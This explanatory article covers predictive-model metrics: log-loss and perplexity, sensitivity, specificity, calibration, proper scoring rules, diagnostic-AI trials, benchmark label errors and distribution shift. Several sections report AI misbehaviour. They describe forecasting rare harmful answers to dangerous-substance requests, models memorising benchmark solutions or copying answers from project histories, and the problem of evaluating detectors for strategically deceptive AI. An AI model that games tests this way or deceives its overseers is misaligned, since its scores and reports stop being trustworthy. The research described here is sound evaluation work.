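# Held-out likelihood, sensitivity and specificity as measures of model performance, and what they leave out about robustness and understanding

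## What do held-out likelihood, sensitivity and specificity measure?

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it. For example, a spam filter takes an email and returns the probability that it is junk, and a language model takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. Held-out likelihood, sensitivity and specificity measure how good such predictions are. Likelihood applies to any model that returns probabilities. Sensitivity and specificity apply to yes-or-no verdicts, and are the standard measures of a diagnostic test in medicine. In machine learning, people compute all three on examples kept out of training.

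### Training data and test data

A model can do well on old examples by memorising them. For example, a table that lists every email in a collection beside its correct label makes no mistakes on those emails but can't classify new ones. Builders therefore fit the model to one part of their data, the training set, and use the other part, the test set or held-out data, only to score the finished model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It became the norm largely because of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. DARPA had paid for grand promises about translation and object recognition, and in the late 1980s it switched to concrete tasks with public training data and scoring on unseen data, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

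The score on a test set matters mainly as an estimate of something else. With $n$ test cases, inputs $x_i$, outcomes $y_i$ and a penalty $\ell$ for each prediction, the test score of a model $f$ is an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

People want to know the expected error $R(f)$, the average penalty over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, $\hat{R}$ is a valid measure of $R$ when the test data had no influence on the model, the test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

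Estimating sensitivity precisely can require a larger test set than you might expect. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 actual positives in a test set, the standard error on that 90% is about 3 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could easily be 85% or 95%. If only one person in a hundred is positive, a test set needs around 10,000 people to include 100 positives.

Developers can unintentionally let the test set influence a model. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes two ways this happens. The more obvious is data contamination, in which test sentences slip into the training data and receive artificially high probabilities. The other happens more slowly. Developers who run the test after every change and keep the changes that help are tuning the model to the test set, even if no test sentence ever enters the training data. The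 textbook recommends using a third portion of the data, the development set, for all intermediate checks, and using the test set only once, or very few times, at the end.

The remaining condition, that test cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases, matters most for the rest of this subject. Statisticians call such draws i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Independence fails if, say, all the test text comes from one author, because a thousand sentences by one person contain much less information about English than a thousand sentences by different people. The "same source" part fails if the model is later used on a different kind of data. Jurafsky and Martin fitted simple word-sequence models to Shakespeare and to the *Wall Street Journal*, generated sentences from each, and found almost no overlap even in short phrases. They write that a model of one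 is "pretty useless" as a predictor of the other. Because the assumption also covers future cases, no amount of past data can fully confirm it.

### Likelihood, cross-entropy and perplexity

Suppose a test set holds three outcomes, and the model gave the outcomes that actually occurred probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The likelihood of the test set is the product, 0.36. Products like this shrink towards zero as the test set grows, so practitioners add logarithms instead and divide by the number of cases:

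$$\frac{\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.9}{3} = \frac{-0.223 - 0.693 - 0.105}{3} \approx -0.34$$

That is the mean log-likelihood, and closer to zero is better. With the sign flipped it becomes the log-loss, here 0.34 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; with base 2 the unit is the bit). Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss, $e^{0.34} \approx 1.41$, and lower is better. In general, for a model $q$:

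$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-loss}}$$

The same quantity is also called cross-entropy. Strictly, cross-entropy compares the model's probabilities with the true ones, which nobody knows. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) explains how the two quantities are connected. At each position, the test text supplies one observed token (a word or a piece of a word), so the evaluator treats that token as having probability 1 and every other token as having probability 0. The cross-entropy then equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed token.

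Perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On a text with four blues and one red, its perplexity would be about 6.6, which is worse than guessing evenly. Perplexity therefore measures a model on a particular text. Jurafsky and Martin also trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for a model that used no context, 170 for one that used the previous word and 109 for one that used the previous two.

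Perplexities are hard to compare across models because they are calculated per token, and models split text into tokens differently. Jurafsky and Martin allow the comparison only between models with identical vocabularies. Suppose one model splits a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens with a log-loss of 2 nats each, for a total of 200. Another splits it into 80 tokens with a log-loss of 2.4 nats each, for a total of 192. The second model has the worse perplexity (11.0 against 7.4) but gives the passage the higher probability. The usual fix is bits per byte, for which *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula: multiply the log-loss per token by the number of tokens, divide by the number of bytes, and divide by $\ln 2$ to convert nats to bits. The first model then scores 0.72 and the second 0.69, so the model that gives the passage the higher probability now has the better score. *Apples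 to Apples?* (2026) notes that Khmer script typically takes three bytes per character where Latin script takes one, so the correction works best within a single language.

### Why a perfect model still has a loss

Let $p$ be the true distribution of outcomes and $q$ the model's. Over many cases the log-loss settles at $-\sum_y p(y) \ln q(y)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$ splits this into two parts:

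$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence from data to model}}$$

The entropy is the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves, which no model with the same inputs can remove. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities. It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise.

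A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.611 nats per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an expected log-loss of 0.765, of which 0.154 is divergence. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an expected log-loss of 0.611, the lowest possible. Jurafsky and Martin write that a perfect language model would give each next word a probability of 1, but that could hold only if the text, unlike the coin, had no uncertainty left in it.

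Two consequences follow. Nobody knows the entropy of English prose, so a log-loss of 2 nats does not show how far the model is from the truth. A difference between two models is easier to read: on the same data the entropy term is the same for both, so the expected gap in log-loss is exactly the gap in divergence. And because the divergence is an average over $p$, rare cases barely count. If a situation arises once in 10,000 cases and the model loses an extra 5 nats on it, the mean rises by 0.0005. (The exception is a flat zero. One observed outcome to which the model gave probability 0 makes the log-loss infinite, so builders make sure that every outcome keeps some probability.)

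### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

When someone has to act on a prediction, a probability has to become a yes or a no. The usual method is to set a threshold and flag every case whose score is at or above it. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was flagged and whether it actually has the condition. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from prostate cancer, using 2,162 men who had raised levels of a blood protein called PSA and then had a biopsy. The score is PSA density, the PSA level divided by the volume of the prostate, and the threshold is 0.08. For teaching purposes, the example treats the biopsy as always right.

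| | Cancer on biopsy | No cancer on biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (0.08 or above) | 489 true positives | 1,400 false positives |
| Not flagged (below 0.08) | 10 false negatives | 263 true negatives |

Sensitivity, which machine learning calls recall or the true positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags (489 out of 499, or 98%). Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it leaves unflagged (263 out of 1,663, or 16%). Both are calculated from the columns of the table, which group cases by true outcome, and a doctor with a new test result does not know the true outcome. The predictive values are calculated from the rows, which group cases by whether the classifier flagged them. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are actual positives (489 out of 1,889, or 26%), and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged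 cases that are actual negatives (263 out of 273, or 96%).

These figures apply only to a PSA density threshold of 0.08. At 0.05, sensitivity rises to 99.6% and specificity falls to 3%. At 0.15, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 57%. The best threshold depends on how serious false negatives are compared with false positives. To judge the score without choosing a threshold, evaluators plot sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

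### The same test in different populations

Take 10,000 people, 1% of whom have some disease, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of the 100 people with the disease the test flags 90. Of the 9,900 without it the test flags 5%, which is 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right: a positive predictive value of about 15%. Now let the prevalence, the share of actual positives in the population, fall to 0.1%. There are 10 people with the disease, 9 of whom the test flags, against about 500 false alarms, and under 2% of alarms are right. The test has not changed at all. In general:

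$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

People find predictive values hard to judge, even when interpreting tests is part of their job. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite the German public health institute's figures for rapid coronavirus tests. With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the positive predictive value is 2.0% at a prevalence of 0.05% and 81.6% at a prevalence of 10%. They gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and participants tended to be confident in their wrong answers. The sample is small and the physicians came from only two hospitals, but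 the result fits decades of earlier findings. A common mistake is to confuse the sensitivity with the predictive value.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading when a condition is rare, because nearly all the verdicts are on healthy people. At 1% prevalence, the test above gets 90 positives and 9,405 negatives right, for an accuracy of just under 95%. A test that never flags anyone is useless, yet its accuracy is 99%. Reporting sensitivity and specificity together reveals the problem, since that test's sensitivity is zero.

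The formula above holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence varies. Monaghan and colleagues defend this as a working assumption but concede that features of the population can change both in practice.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases it gives a 30% probability turn out positive. This is separate from ranking cases correctly. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) test ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked the women well, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. They point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk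 would then get an estimate below 1%.

Log-loss penalizes miscalibrated probabilities, whereas sensitivity and specificity are affected only if the miscalibration moves cases across the decision threshold. For example, in a group of patients of whom 60% have a disease, one model might give every patient a probability of 0.6 and another 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, both models flag the whole group, so their sensitivity and specificity are identical. But the expected log-loss is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second, because the second model has a loss of 4.6 nats on each of the 40% who are healthy. Log-loss is strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score.

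Correcting a model's probabilities can make threshold-based scores look worse. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, every strictly proper measure improved. At the chosen threshold of 10%, sensitivity rose, but specificity and accuracy fell. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have picked the original, even though its probabilities were worse.

Calibration alone does not make a model good. A model that gives everyone the overall prevalence is calibrated but cannot tell any two people apart. Log-loss improves on that baseline only when the model also separates cases from non-cases. In practice, researchers often leave out calibration. *Risk prediction for individual patients* reports a search that found 44 abstracts validating two prominent cardiovascular risk scores. Of these, 96% gave the AUC but only 22% gave any numbers on calibration, even though the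 scores are meant to tell patients their percentage risk.

### What people take a good score to show

A good held-out score is evidence that a model will perform well on average on new cases from the same source. People routinely take it to support one of three broader claims, which should be assessed separately because each requires different evidence.

Held-out likelihood, sensitivity and specificity do not measure robustness, which means keeping acceptable performance under a stated range of changed, rare or deliberately chosen inputs. The i.i.d. assumption excludes changed inputs, and averaging the log-loss gives rare inputs almost no weight. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score logically implies a broader conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, which need their own evidence.

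The other two are both called "understanding". One is the model's grasp of its subject, meaning that what the model has learned corresponds in some way to the states and rules that generate the data. Jurafsky and Martin make a claim of this kind when they write that large language models learn "an enormous amount about language" solely from predicting words. The other is people's grasp of the model, meaning whether they can follow how it reaches its outputs or predict what it will do. The technical word for this is interpretability, although *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) found that the term had no formal technical meaning, and *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) still reports substantial disagreement over which properties make a model interpretable.

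A model can meet one sense of understanding without meeting the other. Anyone can follow the rule "If the barometer is falling, expect rain", but it contains nothing about how rain forms. A large physical simulation of the atmosphere contains much of the physics, but no single person can trace how it arrived at a given forecast. Either could have the better log-loss on next month's weather, and we could not tell from the log-loss which one contained the physics or which one a person could follow.

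## How do these metrics turn a performance goal into something testable?

A clinic may want software to "detect the disease reliably", but no one can test that goal until someone decides which patients it covers, how to establish who has the disease, which metric to use, where to set the threshold, what score on that metric is good enough, and how many patients to examine. These decisions have to come before the results, because otherwise a developer can try several populations and thresholds and report whichever combination looks best.

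### A trial with the pass mark fixed in advance

IDx-DR is a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can end in blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. Staff in primary-care practices would take the photographs, and the program would decide who should see an eye specialist, with no doctor checking the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues designed a trial of the program with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and reported it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018).

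| Decision | Choice in the IDx-DR trial |
|---|---|
| Population | People aged 22 or over with diabetes, no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten US primary-care practices |
| Labels | Majority vote of three expert readers, who had better photographs than the program and never saw its output |
| Metric | Sensitivity and specificity for "more than mild" retinopathy |
| Threshold | Built into the program, which an outside company locked before the trial |
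| Minimum | Sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5% |
| Sample size | 149 people with the disease and 682 without |

The minimum and the sample size together determine the observed sensitivity a program needs to pass. Suppose the true sensitivity were only 75%. With 149 positives, the observed figure would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points and would exceed 82% only 2.5% of the time. The program therefore needed an observed sensitivity of about 82% to pass. If its true sensitivity was 85%, as the researchers anticipated, it had about an 85% chance of reaching that mark. A smaller trial would have required a higher observed figure and would have failed a good program more often.

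At first, too few participants had the disease. Partway through, a statistician who could not see any results switched recruitment towards people with high blood sugar, and the analysis corrected the specificity for this change.

Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had both a result from the program and a complete expert reading. The program flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and did not flag 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both intervals lie above the minimums, and in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the sensitivity as exceeding 85%. The estimate does, but its interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial is strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75% but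 weak evidence that it is above 85%.

The people left out of the analysis could have changed the results. Forty had no complete expert reading. If the program was wrong about all of them, sensitivity falls to 80.7%, with the lower end of the interval still above 75%. For another 33, the program reported that the photographs were unusable, and 10 of those people had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would lower the observed sensitivity to 83%. This is arguably too harsh, since a clinic can refer anyone whose photographs are unusable.

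Later systems have gone through similar trials with higher minimums. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of a rival program, AEYE-DS, that ran between 2020 and 2023 and supported two FDA clearances. The goals were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. In the largest study, sensitivity was 93% (83% to 97%) and specificity was 91% (88% to 94%), so both intervals are entirely above the goals. The two studies with a handheld camera had sensitivities of 92% and 93%, but their intervals start at 79% and 80%, and in one of them the specificity interval also starts below its goal. The paper, several of whose authors work for the manufacturer, counts all three studies as successes. The intervals are wide because few participants had the disease (the percentages imply about 57 people in the largest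 study). In that study, 40% of the people flagged did not have the disease, but this did not count against the program because the trial set no minimum for positive predictive value.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

Neither trial report explains how the developers chose the threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as a matter of patient safety, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. Someone who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can work out the threshold from that.

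Suppose a patient has the disease with probability $p$, a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a miss costs $C_{FN}$. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, because the cost arises only if the patient is healthy. Not flagging has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

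If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the clinic should flag even people who are 95% likely to be healthy. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 5% risk, flagging everyone produces 950 false alarms, while flagging no one produces 50 misses, which are as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

The formula also works in reverse. The 10% threshold that Van Calster and colleagues used for ovarian tumours makes sense if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is fifty times as bad would want a threshold of about 2%. The derivation assumes that correct verdicts do no harm and that every miss is equally bad, and the ratio itself has to come from a judgement about patients' interests.

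Setting thresholds this way also assumes that the predicted probability $p$ is accurate. If all of a model's probabilities are half what they should be, a threshold of 0.048 flags only patients whose real risk is above 0.095, as if a miss were 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times. Developers who plan to use this method therefore need a metric that rewards accurate probabilities.

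### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule gives each probabilistic forecast a number once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes.

Some natural-looking rules fail this. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, and she believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If she claims to be certain of rain, it rises to $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.70$, so she does better by exaggerating.

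Log-likelihood removes that incentive. If the true probability is $p$ and she reports $q$, her expected score is

$$S(q) = p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad S'(q) = \frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The derivative is zero only at $q = p$, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum, which makes log-loss strictly proper. Claiming to be certain of rain, which raised the expected score under the first rule, now gives the worst possible expected score. With more than two outcomes, the same result follows from the KL divergence, which is the expected loss from misreporting.

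The same mathematics applies to a model in training, although it has no private beliefs to report. Training for higher log-likelihood pushes its outputs towards the actual frequencies, while training on the first rule would push them towards 0 and 1. The theory is older than machine learning. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, meteorologists, economists and psychologists took up the idea in the 1970s, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the description in the 2007 version of their paper.

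Setting a minimum is harder for log-likelihood than for sensitivity, because nobody knows the lowest loss that the data allow. One practical option is for a developer to commit in advance to beating a baseline by a set margin. If 20% of patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.2 has a log-loss of 0.50 nats, so with a margin of 0.1 the target could be 0.40 nats or lower.

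### What a run without failures can certify

A sensitivity in the high 80s may be good enough for a screening program. For some failures, though, the acceptable rate is closer to one in 100,000, and testers may never observe one. It is then unclear how much a test with no failures proves.

Let $r$ be the true failure rate and suppose that $n$ independent tests produce no failures. The chance of that is $(1-r)^n$. The usual 95% bound is the value of $r$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

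$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests, and one failure in that many tests would raise it to about 1 in 63,000.

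Small clean runs prove less than they seem to. In the IDx-DR trial, the program flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, one of the most severe forms. But a program that misses 17% of such people would still catch 16 out of 16 about one time in twenty. (That figure comes from the exact equation, since 3/n is slightly too high when n is this small.)

The tests also have to be independent. A set of 300,000 rewordings of 100 prompts is much closer to 100 independent tests than to 300,000.

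### Forecasting failures that the tests never produced

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a language model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while such models process billions a day. At that volume, that rate means tens of thousands of failures daily.

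Jones and colleagues' solution is to estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They can sample many answers to the same query or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model gives one specific harmful answer. An evaluator would normally send each query once and record whether the answer was harmful. Two queries that both failed to get a harmful answer that way might have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and knowing that difference helps predict what will happen at scale.

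Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those will get. Each probability $p$ becomes a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of such scores takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape known as Gumbel. For that shape, the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds rises in a straight line with $\ln n$:

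$$\psi_{\text{top}}(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In terms of probabilities, every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose, hypothetically, that the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, which gives about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for 1 query in 10,000 and 1.7% for 1 in 100,000.

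The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, but the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very effective. For example, 100,000 attempts with a 1 in 100,000 chance each have a 63% chance of at least one success.

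The forecasts depend on assumptions that the rule of three does not need. The straight line holds only if the test set reaches far enough into the tail, and a line fitted to ten points can change a lot with a different sample of queries. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast requires running the larger set. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, which may be right, but they haven't tested it. Both methods also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks that assumption.

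### Unseen problems and correct labels

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct and that the model has not seen the test cases before. SWE-bench Verified shows how badly both assumptions can fail, even in a test the industry relies on. It has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects, most of them real bug reports. The model writes a fix for each problem, and the fix succeeds if the resulting code passes a set of automated tests, including those that accompanied the original human fix. These tests determine which answers count as correct, as the expert readers did in the eye trials.

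The set had already been through one clean-up, in which three developers reviewed each problem. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were still faulty. They checked 40 of the 85 problems that all of the top five systems failed and judged 14 of them invalid, using strict criteria to get an upper bound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and the company concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. That is 16% of the full set, not counting any flaws in the 362 problems that the audit left out.

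For one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. For another, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

If those 82 problems are close to impossible for anyone working from the descriptions, a model without prior knowledge of the problems should score no higher than about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%, and there is good evidence that models had such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material, each reproduced the original fix or the exact problem text for some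 tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed fixes that had passed the automated tests and would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27%) and a separate team of engineers found 249 (34%). Some tests failed correct solutions and others passed incomplete ones, so it isn't obvious whether the reported scores are too high or too low. The forum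 post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another full audit, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Models can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the answers from the projects' own change histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group guards against this in its runs of that older benchmark by deleting each project's later history and cutting off the internet. These steps can't remove what a model memorised in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

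Label errors limit the performance that anyone can demonstrate with a test set. If 5% of the cases labelled positive are actually negative, a perfect classifier has a measured sensitivity of 95%, and nobody can use that set to show that a model reaches 99%. Proper scoring rules such as log-likelihood don't solve this problem, because the expected score is best when a model predicts the labels, including the errors.

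Weak labels can also make a model look better than it is. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. In the laboratory, the experts labelled the same photographs that the program analysed. In the trial, they had stereo photographs that covered more than twice the area, so they could find disease that didn't appear in the program's images. Abràmoff and colleagues list this difference in labelling among the likely reasons for the drop, along with less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

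Bad labels are at least getting easier to find. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports on a method that uses statistics and a language model to flag suspicious questions for people to review. Across nine popular AI benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. That figure is the method's precision, and measuring its sensitivity would also require finding the flawed questions it did not flag.

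### When nobody can identify the positives

For some goals, researchers can't settle a label the way an expert can by looking at a retina again or an engineer can by rereading a test. Several research groups want to build deception detectors, which would predict when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, possibly without behavioural evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers currently lack the examples needed to evaluate one, because they can't confidently label enough cases as deceptive or honest.

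Labelling is hard because a false answer is not enough to make a case positive. The system may be mistaken or may be playing a role that the user asked for. If researchers instructed a model to lie, they would know which answers were lies, but they would only be measuring sensitivity to lying on request. People who want a deception detector mostly worry about systems that deceive without being asked. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and think them valuable but insufficient on their own.

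The rule of three does not help without labels. If a detector raises no alarm in 300,000 conversations, there may have been no deception to find, or the detector may have missed all of it.

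## Do good scores survive a change of conditions?

A held-out score estimates how a model will do on new cases from the source that supplied the test set. But hospitals often buy models built on other hospitals' patients, and they keep using them for years while their own patients and equipment change. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the test data and the data the model is used on. How much a shift hurts performance depends on what changed and which metric you look at.

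### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is in prevalence. Suppose a disease becomes rarer, but people who have it look the same to the model as before, and so do people who don't. Each positive then has the same chance of a flag as before, so sensitivity, specificity and the whole ROC curve stay put. Positive predictive value falls. Log-loss changes too, because the model's probabilities have the old prevalence built into them. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct them with Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one,

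$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For example, a model from a clinic with 10% prevalence gives a patient a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.25. At a clinic with 1% prevalence, the correction divides the odds by 11, and the patient's probability becomes 2.2%.

Sensitivity and specificity stay fixed in this way only if the positives and the negatives each keep the same make-up. Often they don't. Suppose a test catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. At a referral hospital where 80% of the cases are severe, its sensitivity is

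$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$$

At a screening clinic where 30% of cases are severe, sensitivity is $0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 70.5\%$. It has dropped by 17.5 points because the case mix changed, even though the test still detects the same share of severe cases and of mild cases. Specificity can change in the same way, because some clinics see more people without the disease who have harmless conditions that resemble it. Prevalence and case mix also tend to change together, because places with more disease often see more advanced disease.

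The inputs can also change. A new camera or a different tissue stain produces a different image of the same patient, and a model's score on the old images does not limit how badly it can perform on the new ones.

Finally, the relation between input and label can change, so that the same evidence supports a different answer. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to treat green backgrounds as a sign of cows, which fails on a camel in a meadow. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the problem by splitting the input into two parts, $x = (x^c, x^s)$. Between training and use, $p(x^c \mid y)$ stays the same for the first part (the animal), while $p(x^s \mid y)$ changes for the second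 (the background). A model that relies on $x^s$ has learned a spurious correlation.

| What changes | Sensitivity and specificity | AUC | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Same | Same | Usually changes, but the new prevalence is enough to correct the probabilities |
| Case mix | Usually change, even if the model handles each type of case as before | Usually changes | Usually changes |
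| Inputs, such as a new camera | Can move in either direction | Same if the ranking of cases survives | Usually gets worse |
| Relation between input and label | Can become worse than guessing | Can fall below 0.5 | Can be worse than giving everyone the prevalence |

### A threshold that works at only one hospital

Suppose a program gives healthy patients scores that average 0 and diseased patients scores that average 2, with a bell-shaped spread of standard deviation 1 in each group. If the program flags scores above 1, its sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and its AUC is 0.92. A second hospital has a scanner that makes darker images, which lowers every score by 1. This doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the ROC curve and the AUC stay the same. But with the threshold still at 1, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 98%, so the program now misses half the patients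 with the disease even though its AUC hasn't changed.

To reveal such a shift, Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, suggest reporting, alongside the AUC, how far sensitivity and specificity move between two datasets at the same threshold $\tau$, averaged over thresholds:

$$D = \int_0^1 \left[(\text{sens}_1(\tau) - \text{sens}_2(\tau))^2 + (\text{spec}_1(\tau) - \text{spec}_2(\tau))^2\right] d\tau$$

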